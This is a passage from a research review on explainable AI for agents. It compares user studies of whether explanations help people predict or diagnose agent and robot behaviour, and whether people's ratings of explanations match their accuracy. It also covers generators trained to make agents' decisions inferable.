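Compared with the tree or the program, the modified text improved the prediction scores of people with little computer science experience more than those of experienced people. Against the tree, this difference was an estimated 2.2 points, which nearly cancels the tree's lead of 2.5. If that lead is the estimate for experienced people, as the figures suggest, then inexperienced people did about equally well with both formats. This reading is uncertain because the paper does not specify how the regression coded experience. The main result may describe the 46 workers who reported any computer science experience better than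 it describes the other 185.

Experience also made people rate the program more favourably compared with the text. One worker unfamiliar with the program said it made them "second guess" their first choice, and another called it "functionally useless" for the task.

Participants' background seems to have mattered less in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, which used Ms. Pac-Man agents. Its 100 participants reported their age, gender, education, and knowledge of AI and the game. Together these explained 22% of the variation in accuracy, and the researchers concluded that none was a useful predictor. Expertise may matter more with trees and programs, which people have to learn to read, than with videos and pictures.

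If different readers need different explanations, one solution is to let them choose. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people's preferences indicate which explanation to give them. Tambwekar and Gombolay also worked on this study, so the two studies are not independent. Participants directed a simulated car through an unfamiliar city. At each junction, an assistant recommended a turn and justified it with a sentence, a decision tree or a feature-importance map, a picture highlighting the parts of the scene that supposedly mattered.

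About 30% of the recommendations were wrong. Participants had learned beforehand to recognize these by their explanations, which contained an irrelevant feature such as the weather. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand. The task tested whether people noticed an irrelevant feature that the researchers had deliberately included, which is closer to finding faults than to predicting what an agent will do.

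In the first of two experiments, 30 people used all three formats and ranked sentences first, maps second and trees last. They also accepted fewer wrong recommendations with sentences than with maps, so the format they liked best helped them on this measure. But a larger share of their mistakes came one after another with sentences or maps than with trees. Silva and colleagues suggest that a tree makes it easier to see why the last decision was wrong. People also spent longest on the trees, and the extra time may itself have helped.

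That ranking is an average over all participants. When the researchers grouped people by favourite format, they found no sign that people performed best with the format they preferred, although the groups were small.

In the second experiment, with 60 new participants, software picked the format at each junction. It kept two probability distributions over the three formats for each person. One, d_P, favoured formats the person had asked to see again, and the other, d_T, favoured formats with which the person had made few mistakes. A balanced version of the software mixed the two:

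$$d_B = \lambda\, d_P + (1-\lambda)\, d_T$$

A neural network predicted which way the person was about to turn. If that turn would be correct, λ was high and the person's preference counted for more, but if it would be a mistake, performance counted for more.

People accepted more wrong recommendations and took longer routes with a version that followed only their preferences than with the balanced version. At the junctions, they were more likely to say that they wanted to see the preference-only version's explanations again. Afterwards, however, they did not judge that version better at respecting their preferences. They also did not judge a version that considered only performance significantly worse than the balanced one. Silva and colleagues think that people cared less about the format of the explanations as long as they were making progress. People could tell whether they were making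 progress because a wrong turn led straight to a roadblock.

### Liking an explanation and being right

People have no roadblock to warn them when they misread an agent's goal. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, where guessing would pick the right goal 25% of the time, everyone tried four kinds of explanation and rated each from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Correct goal | Understanding | Ease of identifying goal | Overall confidence |
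|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 | 3.48 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 | 2.94 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 | 3.25 |
| Map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 | 2.98 |

The video came first on every measure, so choosing the highest-rated explanation would also have given the most accurate predictions. But the reward forecast was second in accuracy and last in all three ratings, although its accuracy lead over the lower-ranked explanations came almost entirely from one agent whose negative rewards revealed its goal. The sentence is more troubling because people rated it nearly as high for understanding as the video, yet they did little better with it than by guessing.

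Confidence in single answers followed a similar pattern. With the video, people were confident or very confident in 271 of their 400 answers, and 57% of those were right, compared with 46% of the rest. With the sentence, they were confident or very confident in 220 answers, and 28% of those were right, compared with 30% of the rest. Confidence was therefore a weak sign of accuracy only when the explanation helped people identify the goal. People who have only the sentence can't tell from their own confidence whether it has helped them do so.

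The researchers conclude that self-reports can't establish whether an explanation works. They also admit that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and that four questions per method is a small number.

Hase and Bansal looked for the same link in 2020 with their film-review and income models. In the counterfactual test, students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed "why the system thought what it did". If ratings tracked how much an explanation helped, students should have predicted better after explanations they rated highly.

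Hase and Bansal did not find that people predicted better with explanations they rated more highly. For film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For incomes, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. They point out that this does not prove there is no link. A gain of 5 points per step would be substantial over a seven-point scale, so the study was too small to distinguish a useful link from none.

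The comparison of methods also gave mixed results. LIME approximates the model near a given input with a simple weighted sum and shows which features counted most. On the income data it had the highest average rating and the largest gain in accuracy, 11.25 points. On film reviews it again had the highest rating, but accuracy rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance. A composite that showed students four kinds of explanation at once was among the best rated on both sets of data but did not clearly improve prediction on either. Students may have taken the amount of information as a sign of quality.

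### Predicting an AI and working with one

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that prediction tests also have a weakness. They simulated an AI that judged whether a plate of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat and was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI considered similar and left people to work out what the plates had in common. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized.

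In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's verdict. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar plates or listed ingredients, and 62% of them preferred the similar plates. In the second experiment, people judged the food themselves, with the AI's recommendation and explanation to help them. Of the 65 people who saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and most also trusted them more.

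When the AI was right, these people did about equally well with both kinds of explanation. When it was wrong, they gave the correct answer 63% of the time with the similar plates but only 48% with the ingredient lists. Yet they preferred the ingredient lists. Nobody could have seen this problem from the prediction experiment, where people showed no difference in accuracy between the two kinds and preferred the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

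The researchers attribute the difference between the two experiments to effort. People who have to predict an AI must study its explanations, whereas people who want to know whether a meal is fatty can skip them. Participants in the first experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding. The researchers suspect that participants in the second avoided the work by accepting whatever the AI recommended, and may also have assumed that the more demanding explanation was the more competent one. In a small follow-up, 11 people did the realistic task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay attention. However, these participants were mostly graduate students in a laboratory, so they may have differed from the online workers in other ways too.

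The same doubt applies to the highway study. Workers predicted the car's behavior better with a decision tree, but predicting was their assigned task. A passenger without that task might never read the tree, and might learn more from two sentences of text that they read in full.

### When ratings and performance rose together

The clearest agreement between preference and prediction comes from a study of robot teams. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) explains groups of agents that each follow their own policy and see only what is near them. The software runs the policies many times, records which tasks come before which, and fills in sentence templates. An explanation might state that task A must be complete before agents 2 and 4 can do task C, and that task B "may" need to be, which means the order of B and C is unclear.

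The researchers compared these explanations with those from an older method that explains each agent separately and merges the results. Twenty-one people used both to predict the behaviour of a search-and-rescue team, answering questions about when agents would do a task, why they had not done it, and what they would do next. They got significantly more answers right with the new explanations on all three kinds of question. They also rated the new explanations higher on all seven scales, including understanding, satisfaction and trust.

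A companion study with 20 people tested summaries of whole policies. Participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new method and 3.1 with the older one, but of the seven ratings, only completeness was significantly higher for the new method. Participants learned their scores before giving their ratings, so even people who knew they had done better did not clearly prefer the summary that had helped them. Boggess and colleagues suggest that the older method's flowcharts looked more familiar. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a modest preference.

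Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a large improvement on both kinds of measure in *SIMXAI*. They took TalkToModel, a chatbot that answers questions about a diabetes prediction model, and replaced the part that handles conversation with a large language model. The language model works out what the user wants, calls the right tool and puts the result into words. They did not change the predictions and explanations behind the chatbot.

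Thirty laypeople used both versions. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 59.0% to 92.1%, or from 53.3% to 84.1% if questions they marked as unanswerable count as wrong. The average rating for clear communication rose from 3.33 to 4.60 out of 5, and 80% of participants preferred the new version.

People could answer these questions without predicting the model's behavior themselves. Many questions asked for facts, such as a patient's recorded value, the model's prediction or the feature that most affected that prediction. Others asked what the model would predict if a value changed, but participants could ask the chatbot and copy its answer. The old version often mishandled such questions. In one example, a user asked what would happen if the patient's glucose were 50, then asked "What if it was 105?", and the chatbot changed the patient's body mass index to 105 instead.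 Users could see that the old version was not helping them, and rated it lower. The study shows that the new version delivered information better, but not that its users came to understand the model well enough to do without the chatbot.

People also recognize good directions when they can see the map. For Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, 50 people wrote 1,200 messages to guide a partner to a treasure in a maze-like dungeon. The writers saw the whole map, while the partner would see only the nearby squares. A language model turned each message into guidance for a simulated navigator, and the researchers scored the message by how the navigator fared:

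$$U = -\alpha\,\text{Replan} - \beta\,\text{Len} + \gamma\,\text{Succ}$$

Replan is how often the navigator needed the message reinterpreted, Len is the length of the navigator's shortest successful path, and Succ is the share of attempts that reached the treasure. The weights α, β and γ set how much each counts. The researchers then picked a good, a medium and a bad message for each of 24 maps.

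Another 50 people rated the good messages as more helpful than the medium ones, and the medium ones as more helpful than the bad. A further 150 people who navigated with the messages took paths that were on average 7.7 steps shorter than those of 50 people who had no message. Each increase in quality level shortened the path by about 3.7 steps. Ratings and performance both rose with the computed score, but Zhou and colleagues did not report whether the individual messages with the highest ratings also produced the shortest paths, which would have been a more direct test.

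People gave high ratings to 15 messages that the simulated navigator often failed to use. These averaged 35 words and often counted out steps. The navigator did well with another 19 that people rated lower, which were about half as long and relied on landmarks. People seem to have taken detail as a sign of care. But the navigator was a language model and a planner, and a human partner might have coped with the longer messages.

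### Why the studies disagree

The studies compared different things. In the highway study, all four formats explained the same policy, so people who preferred one format were mostly reacting to its presentation. The robot-team explanations, the two chatbots and the dungeon messages differed in substance. The weaker option left out steps, misunderstood questions or gave vague directions, which readers can often notice. When explanations vary widely in how much useful information they contain, ratings and performance are likely to agree because the bad ones do poorly on both. Choosing between two competent explanations is harder, and ratings may be misleading in that case.

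Whether people can see the result also matters. People who rated the dungeon messages could see the whole map, so they could check whether "top-left corner" was true. The chatbot's users knew when they had failed to get an answer, and drivers in the simulated city hit roadblocks. The highway and Ms. Pac-Man papers describe no feedback on whether people's predictions were right. Without that feedback, people had to judge an explanation by how it felt to read.

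The results for summaries of robot teams do not fit this account. Those summaries differed in content and people knew their scores, yet most of the ratings hardly changed. None of these studies varied only the feedback or only the content. The account is a plausible interpretation of a few mostly small experiments, with tasks that range from predicting what a car will do to judging a plate of food.

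None of the explanations in these studies came from a generator trained on people's explanations of an agent. The highway and robot-team studies used templates and diagrams based on the policy. Researchers or crowd workers wrote the text in the city and dungeon studies, and the diabetes chatbot used a language model to put the output of existing tools into words. Even the modified text in the highway study, which people overrated, described the car's real policy. A Frogger rationale is at least as easy to read, but it isn't drawn from the agent's policy, and a wrong reason can still fit the board and the move. By the account above, people's ratings of such rationales would be a poor guide to how well the rationales help them predict the agent.

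## Do generated explanations help people diagnose a robot's failures or predict its next action?

The Frogger design can produce explanations that people can use, if its training examples contain the right information. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, trained a similar encoder-decoder network to explain why a robot had stopped working. People who read its explanations were significantly better at naming the fault than people who read no explanation, but the evidence that they chose better remedies is weaker.

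### What a person needs to know about a failure

The robot was a simulated Fetch, which has wheels and one arm. It had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Das and colleagues made it fail in six ways:

| What failed | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Detecting the object | The object was missing, or something hid it |
| Moving the arm | The object was too far away, or too close to other objects |
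| Navigating | The robot had lost track of its position, or its controller had failed |

Some of these causes, such as a missing carton, are visible in a picture of the scene. Others are internal to the robot, so an onlooker can't see them.

The researchers first wrote explanations by hand to find out what they should contain. For a hidden object, they compared four versions:

- Action-based: the robot could not find the object.
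- Context-based: the robot could not find the object because it was hidden from view.
- Action-based with history: the robot finished scanning the objects where it was, but could not find the one it wanted.
- Context-based with history: the same, with the reason that the object was hidden from view.

They tested these on 70 crowd workers, after excluding 10 others who had got everything right before seeing any explanations. Each person watched three successful runs, then six failures without explanations, then 12 more failures with one of the four kinds of explanation or with none. For every failure, participants identified the cause and a solution. The group without explanations showed how much people improved through practice alone, a check that Hase and Bansal's study lacked.

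The researchers measured each person's improvement in F1 score between the two rounds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For a given cause, precision (P) is how often people are right when they name it, and recall (R) is how often they name it when it is the cause. Someone who blamed a hidden object for every failure would have perfect recall for that cause but poor precision.

People who read context-based explanations improved more at naming the cause of a failure than people who read action-based explanations (p = 0.014) or no explanation (p = 0.0012). They also improved more at choosing a solution than people who read no explanation (p = 0.007). People who read explanations with history did better than people who read none, but the researchers report no significant advantage over explanations without history. The researchers chose context with history for their generator because it had the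 highest scores on both tasks.

The context-based explanations stated the cause, so asking people to name it partly tested their reading. Choosing a solution is more informative, because people had to work out what to do about a hidden object. An earlier workshop paper gives better evidence on choosing solutions. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020) compared action-based explanations, context-based explanations and no explanations in a study of 45 people. People given context-based explanations chose significantly more correct solutions than either of the other groups.

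People's opinions roughly matched their performance in that study. Both kinds of explanation helped people identify the failed action and made them more confident about which one it was. Compared with no explanation, only context-based explanations made finding a solution seem significantly easier.

### Training a generator on real causes

The generator's encoder takes in the names of the objects in the area that matters for the task. The network combines the encoder's summary with the name of the target object and measurements including the robot's speed, its distance from the target and its destination, and how close the target is to other objects. It also includes a code for each of the robot's actions, which is 0 if the action is under way, 1 if it is complete and −1 if it has failed. The decoder generates the explanation from this combined input.

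Das and colleagues collected 60 simulations in a kitchen and 12 in an office with different objects and places. In the last ten moments of each simulation, the robot kept retrying the failed action. They labelled each of these moments with an explanation that included context and history, and the normal moments before the failure with plain descriptions, such as "robot moving to dining table". They trained ten versions of the network, each on 48 of the kitchen simulations, and tested them on the office simulations.

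On average, 81.81% of the explanations for office failures matched the correct wording exactly. The network built its sentences word by word, but its main task was to pick the right cause from six known ones, much like the first Frogger network, which learned to reproduce a grammar. Many of its errors involved the arm, where it confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others. More worryingly, when the robot's motors malfunctioned, the workshop version described the robot as navigating normally 19.6% of the time.

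The researchers then gave 41 new people hand-written explanations, generated ones or none for the 12 office failures. People who read generated explanations improved significantly more at naming the fault than people who read none (p = 0.0005). For choosing the remedy, hand-written explanations had a significant advantage over none (p = 0.038), but the advantage of generated ones fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). The generated and hand-written explanations did not differ significantly on either task.

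Das and colleagues conclude that the generated explanations were just as effective as the hand-written ones, but with only 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. They also chose the network that had performed best on the office simulations, then showed people its explanations of those same scenes. The network might do less well in a third setting.

The office was new to the network, but all six causes of failure had appeared in the kitchen, and each office object or place had a kitchen counterpart. The study therefore shows that the generator could recognize familiar faults in a new place. The researchers left unfamiliar faults to future work.

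### Why the labels matter

The Frogger labels were the reasons players gave for their own moves, which might be unrelated to why an agent made the same move. Das and colleagues caused every failure themselves, so they could label it with its real cause. They argue that rationales like those from Frogger could not distinguish between robot errors that look alike.

A robot standing still in a kitchen may be lost or have failed motors, and it looks the same either way. A generator trained on onlookers' guesses, with only the picture as input, would have to give the same explanation for both faults. One trained on the real causes can learn to distinguish the faults if its inputs differ between them. It also receives the robot's measurements and action codes, which a person watching doesn't have, so its explanations can give people new information, whereas a Frogger rationale adds none for an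 ideal observer who has seen the board and the move.

AI agents also benefit from learning the real cause. *LEAF* (2026) gave robot-controlling agents different information about a failed attempt before they tried again. Telling Claude Opus 5.5 the hidden cause raised its success rate from 43% to 93%, which was most of the improvement it got from being told the repair. Learning only the measured error helped less. The benchmark's designers supplied these causes, so the result shows how much a correct explanation helps, but not how often a generator would produce one.

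Researchers can easily write labels of this kind for faults they create themselves, but it is much harder to label the choices of an agent that has learned its own policy, because nobody may know why it prefers one action to another. Das and colleagues also assumed that the robot's plan was sound and explained only what interrupted it. Someone could become good at fixing this robot without learning to predict what it would choose to do.

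### Learning chess from a program's reasons

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, worked with Stockfish, a chess program whose reasons were available. Stockfish evaluates positions by combining more than 100 factors, such as how many legal moves a player has and how much danger the king is in. Their software found the factors that contributed most to a recommended move and described them in prewritten wording. A second version added facts that the scoring formula does not explicitly include, such as an upcoming capture, check or checkmate.

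Sixty people who knew the rules of chess but weren't experts played nine endgames a day for three days. Nobody had help in six of each day's games, which tested what they had learned. In the other three, one group still had no help, a second saw the best move highlighted, and two more saw the highlighted move with a rationale, based either on Stockfish's factors alone or on those factors and the added chess facts.

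Only the players whose rationales included the added facts did significantly better than the unaided group, both in games won and in move quality. They also won more games than players who saw only highlighted moves, although their moves were not significantly better. Players whose rationales used only Stockfish's factors did not do significantly better than the highlighted-moves group on either measure. However, the two rationale groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't establish that the added facts caused the improvement.

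On the first two days, players given the Stockfish-only rationales were significantly more likely than unaided players to think they had improved, even though they did not play significantly better overall.

These players were trying to win, and nobody asked them to predict Stockfish's moves. The researchers used Stockfish's ratings to judge moves, so a player with a high score was choosing moves that Stockfish also favoured. But noticing a checkmate helps someone play well against any opponent, even if they have learned little about Stockfish.

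### Explaining a copy of the policy

Researchers can explain an agent's choices without labels for its reasons by having a language model describe a simpler copy of the policy. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) did this for the search-and-rescue engineer described earlier and its partner, a medic, using a decision tree as the copy and GPT-4 to describe it.

They looked for the tree that best reproduced the agent's actions:

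$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi^*}\big[\mathcal{L}(s, a, \pi)\big]$$

Here π* is the agent's policy, Π is the set of trees they allowed, and the loss L is high when a tree's choice in state s differs from the agent's action a. If a tree learns only from the agent's own runs, one early mistake can take it into situations the agent never visited, where it is likely to make more mistakes. The researchers therefore used DAgger, which also lets the tree act, records what the agent would have done in the situations the tree reaches, and refits the tree with these examples included.

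In the 2025 version of the work, Zhang and colleagues report that the trees matched the agents' actions between 83% and 100% of the time in search and rescue, 78% in *Pac-Man*, and 75% in a simple navigation game. When the tree and the agent disagree, the system gives no explanation. This prevents some false explanations, but the unexplained moves may include the agent's strangest. Even when the two agree, the tree may have reached the same action for a different reason.

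The prompt also contained the rules of the environment and three worked examples, and told the language model to explain the agent's policy instead of inventing its own reasons. To see how much the tree contributed, Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 either a sample of the agent's past situations and actions or no information about its behaviour. The most revealing cases were ambiguous moves, like the engineer's step east, which fitted both a rescuing and an exploring strategy. When the agent was actually exploring, GPT-4's results over 20 cases were:

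| Information about the agent | Identified its strategy | Predicted its next action |
|---|---|---|
| Tests from the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Sample of past behaviour | 0% | 5% |
| None | 0% | 30% |

Without the tree, GPT-4's output tended to reflect the assumption that the agent was trying to rescue people as soon as possible, which is a sensible guess about a rescue robot. People made the same assumption. In a small study, ten people could ask the language model follow-up questions. They found this helpful mainly when the agent was exploring and its behaviour surprised them.

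GPT-4 sometimes predicted an agent's actions without understanding its strategy. A third kind of agent ignored victims and rubble and followed a fixed route. With a sample of past behaviour, GPT-4 predicted 65% of this agent's next actions but identified its strategy only 5% of the time. It noticed that the agent moved north and south but did not work out why. With the tree, it identified the strategy 80% of the time but predicted only 40% of the next actions, because the tests behind one move often contained too little information about the next.

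### Can people predict the agent too?

The 2023 study recorded only which explanations people preferred. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues asked 29 people, mostly university students, to watch an agent and predict its next move, then read an explanation and predict again. The explanations came from the decision tree, a sample of past behaviour, a template that listed the tree's tests, or a human expert. In a separate task, people chose the more helpful explanation from each pair.

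| Tree-based explanation compared with | Predicting the next move | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Tree-based better (odds ratio 14.2) | Not tested |
| Past-behaviour explanation | Tree-based better (18.1) | No significant difference |
| Template | Tree-based better (4.0) | Tree-based preferred |
| Human expert | No significant difference | Human expert preferred |

These odds ratios follow the paper's appendix because its main text assigns the same numbers to different comparisons. An odds ratio of 14.2 means that the odds of a correct prediction were 14.2 times as high, not that people were right 14 times as often. For example, if 30% of predictions were right without an explanation, about 86% would be right with one.

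The improvement is large, and people achieved it with generated text, but their preferences didn't reflect it. They predicted far better with the tree-based explanations than with the past-behaviour ones, yet didn't significantly prefer them. In interviews, after seeing what the agent did next, some admitted that a past-behaviour explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more because it could have been true of a different agent.

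The test was also fairly easy to pass with a good explanation. The instructions told people to base their prediction on the explanation they had just read. A tree-based explanation often names the room the agent is heading for, so the reader only has to work out the next step towards it. Such an explanation is useful to someone working beside a robot, but the test doesn't show that people could predict the agent's actions later without an explanation.

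The robot-team study by Boggess and colleagues came closer to testing this. For questions about why agents had not done a task, people read an explanation of a failure on one map and then predicted the agents' behaviour on another. The new explanations had a larger advantage over the older method's on these questions than on the other two kinds, relative to the spread in people's scores.

### Invented details

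Language models sometimes add false details, called hallucinations. In the search-and-rescue tests, Zhang and colleagues found them in 0% to 15% of tree-based explanations, depending on the agent's strategy and situation. For explanations generated without any information about the agent's behaviour, the range was 12% to 60%. Giving GPT-4 a sample of past behaviour sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no information, apparently because it was more cautious when it had less information.

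About half of the past-behaviour explanations that people read in the 2023 study contained made-up information. The 40 participants preferred tree-based explanations overall, and their preference was about as strong when the alternative contained made-up information as when it didn't. They might not have noticed it, or might not have cared.

In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues asked people to mark false information in the explanations. They found no significant link between the explanations people marked and the ones that contained invented information, and concluded that people can't reliably detect it. That conclusion is uncertain because the estimated odds ratio was 1.62, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 10. The data are therefore also consistent with people being quite good at spotting invented information.

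Invented details in the explanations also had no significant effect on how well people predicted the agent's actions. Some, such as a false claim about a distant room, may not have mattered for its next move. Such details could still mislead an engineer looking for a fault.

### Newer explanations of robot failures

Several newer systems use language models to explain robot failures, but their developers have mostly tested them without people. *RAIDER* (2025) describes a system that uses software tools to check the robot's surroundings. The system explained 88.83% of problems correctly, and the evaluation measured whether its explanations led to successful automated recovery plans. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) reports accuracies between 78% and 100% for different kinds of explanation and recovery suggestion, and leaves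 a user study to future work.

*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) did test people, but with requests for help instead of explanations. Three language models wrote 24 requests, such as one asking somebody to connect two robot parts, and 70 people tried to carry them out in an online game. Half saw extra information, such as labels on the parts, and succeeded in 73.9% of trials. The other half got the same requests without that information and succeeded in 57.5%.

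People who wrote requests in an earlier part of the study left a similar gap, even though they knew what their readers might lack. In the repair task, people without labels did better when a request described a part's colour or shape as well as naming it. Similarly, an explanation of a fault could give the true cause and still not help someone who doesn't recognize the part it names.

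## Can a generator be trained to make an agent's decisions predictable?

Das and colleagues had labels giving the real reasons for robot failures, but nobody has such labels for the decisions of an agent that learned its own policy. Developers can instead reward a generator more when an observer can use its explanation to work out what the agent did. Yang and colleagues trained a generator this way. From its explanations, a language model correctly inferred 76% of a StarCraft agent's actions, compared with 58% for a generator that only imitated examples. Their results on exam questions are weaker evidence, because the "decision" to infer there was the correct answer.

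### Rewarding the inference instead of the wording

The Frogger generators learned by making players' explanations more probable. The new objective contains no human explanations. In simplified form, it is:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[R(a, c, e)\big]$$

Here c is the context (the situation and what led up to it), a is the agent's decision, and e is the generator's explanation. The reward R is high if an observer who has read c and e would pick a.

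Yang and colleagues hide the agent's decision from the generator so that it can't get the full reward just by stating that decision. In the StarCraft task, a small team of units fights an enemy team. The generator receives four consecutive situations that one unit faced, along with the unit's actions in the first three. It then has to analyse the reasoning behind the fourth action. One scenario has 12 possible actions, such as moving north or attacking a particular enemy.

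Training has four steps:

1. The generator, a language model with 8 billion parameters, learns to imitate explanations by OpenAI's o1-mini, which was told the decisions.
2. The generator writes three explanations for each training case. Three language models, called proxies, stand in for human readers. Each reads the context and an explanation, then gives every candidate decision a score.
3. Another model, a rectified flow, learns to produce such scores and replaces the proxies as the source of rewards.
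4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO makes well-rewarded explanations more probable, while limiting how much each update can change the generator.

The researchers go through steps 2 to 4 twice, because a third round added little.

The generator also earns a separate reward for each sentence, equal to the change in the probability of the true decision when the observer reads that sentence:

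$$r_k = p(a \mid c, s_1, \ldots, s_k) - p(a \mid c, s_1, \ldots, s_{k-1})$$

Suppose an observer who has read only the context gives the true action a probability of 10%. The probability changes to 15% after the first sentence of the explanation, 60% after the second and 55% after the third. Each sentence's reward is the change in probability, so the rewards are 0.05, 0.45 and −0.05. They add up to 0.45, the final probability minus the starting one. This is a simulatability gain for a single decision, measured in probability instead of right and wrong answers. The generator earns a further reward of 1 at the end if the predicted decision is correct.

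### Smoothing the proxies' scores

Rectified flows are best known from image generation. This one starts from random numbers, one for each candidate decision, and moves them gradually to a plausible set of scores. A network φ learns which way to move them by minimizing:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|(z_1 - z_0) - \varphi(t, z_t \mid c, e)\big\|^2, \qquad z_t = t\,z_1 + (1-t)\,z_0$$

Here z₀ is the random start, z₁ is a proxy's scores, and z_t is a point on the straight line between them. Different starts lead to different scores, which is meant to reflect readers' disagreement about explanations. The reward uses the average of these scores.

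Yang and colleagues train the flow only on explanations from which a proxy picked the true decision, then use it to score all of them. They hope it will recognize good explanations even when the proxies picked the wrong decision from them. In a law question about a woman who slipped on an egg roll, the explanation pointed to answer B because the egg roll had been on the floor for a substantial time. A proxy gave answer A a probability of 93%, but the flow favoured B. The researchers also had o1-mini sort the explanations on which the proxies failed into sound and unsound ones. The flow picked the true decision for about 80% of the sound explanations and only about 5% of the unsound ones, so it appears to have used the explanation rather than just guessing from the context.

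They also offer a mathematical guarantee. It assumes that a proxy's scores are human scores plus random noise, which follows a bell curve, averages zero and has the same spread, σᵣ, for every candidate decision. The claimed bound is:

$$W_2(p_{\text{flow}}, p) \le \varepsilon + L\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}\,|\sigma - \sigma_r|$$

W₂ measures the distance between the flow's distribution of scores and the human distribution, p. The error ε measures how poorly the flow fits the proxies, |𝒜| is the number of candidate decisions, and σ is the spread of the random starting numbers, which the researchers choose. L limits how much the flow can magnify differences between starting points. If the flow fits the proxies well and the researchers guess the noise level correctly, the rewards will be close to those people would give.

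The proof doesn't establish this. One step treats the distance between the proxies' scores and human scores as zero, although the paper's next lemma gives it as √|𝒜| σᵣ. With that term restored, the bound is no better than the one for training without a flow. If the flow fits the proxies perfectly and σ equals σᵣ, it reproduces their distribution exactly, including the noise. The assumption that errors average out to zero is also doubtful, because a language model can regularly misread a certain kind of sentence.

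The flow may still work for reasons other than matching the noise level, which seems to matter little. Changing σ² from 0.5 to 5 lowered accuracy on StarCraft only from 0.772 to 0.761. Removing the part of the flow that attends to the context and explanation lowered it much more, to 0.662.

### How well observers inferred the decisions

GPT-4o was the observer in the main tests. The MMLU questions were professional exam questions in medicine, law, accounting and psychology, and the MathQA questions were math word problems. ReFT, one of the strongest rival methods, combines imitating step-by-step reasoning with reinforcement learning.

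| Training | StarCraft | MMLU | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.582 | 0.689 | 0.667 |
| Rewards straight from the proxies | 0.640 | 0.703 | 0.694 |
| ReFT | 0.722 | 0.743 | 0.763 |
| Rewards from the flow | 0.764 | 0.772 | 0.804 |
| Rewards from the flow, without imitation first | 0.457 | 0.605 | 0.634 |

The flow's rewards gave the best results on all three, but they didn't replace imitation. Without imitation, the rewards led to lower accuracy on StarCraft than imitation alone, and two other methods did slightly better than the flow on MathQA.

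Yang and colleagues also gave 45 people three MathQA problems each. For every explanation, participants chose the answer they thought it was "leading to". They chose the true decision 89.2% of the time with the flow-trained generator, 63.5% with ReFT and 59.1% with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse explanations. Participants also preferred the flow-trained generator's explanations: 60% found them the most logical and 60% found them the least demanding.

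### Predicting the agent or solving the problem

On MMLU and MathQA, however, the true decision comes from the answer key. According to the paper's appendix, o1-mini produced the training explanations from each question "and its correct answer". These tests have no agent whose choices might differ from the correct ones, so a generator can succeed by solving the problem, and it would not be rewarded for faithfully explaining how a language model reached a wrong answer.

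In one problem from the human test, a shopkeeper gives a 5% discount and still makes a profit of 31.1%, and participants had to say what the profit would have been without the discount. The right answer is 38%, but one explanation contains an algebra mistake and gives 33.1%. A participant who followed it correctly would have chosen "None of these" and been marked wrong. The accuracies therefore largely measure how often each generator solved the problem. This may also be why people preferred the explanations that led them to the right answer, since correct working is usually easier to follow. Participants also saw the problems and could have solved some unaided, but the study had no condition without explanations to measure how often.

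StarCraft is a better test because the decisions came from a policy that an agent had learned. But Yang and colleagues didn't test people on it. They had GPT-4o infer the same action that the explanation was about. An explanation could therefore succeed by simply stating the action, so the researchers masked any explicit statement of the decision. Accuracy fell by only 2.1 points on StarCraft, 1.8 on MMLU and 3.6 on MathQA. This shows that the generator was not relying on naming the decision, although a text can point to one action without naming it. The masked explanations still gave no information about what the agent would do in a different situation.

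The generator has to predict the action to write such an explanation, so it is partly a copy of the policy. In a fourth test, Yang and colleagues used it as a policy, having it break tasks down into actions for simulated household robots. The robots succeeded 70.2% of the time. The StarCraft accuracy is similar to the fidelity score of a decision tree that imitates an agent. But the generator's stated reasons may have nothing to do with its prediction, unlike a tree's tests, which determine its choice.

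One StarCraft explanation correctly indicates a move north. The reasons given are that the unit probably wanted a better vantage point or was avoiding threats, and that north may offer better cover than east. With no enemies in view, the same reasons would have suited a move in almost any direction. Similarly, a generator trained on the invented Frogger agent that always moves right could let an observer infer every move correctly while giving a false idea of the policy.

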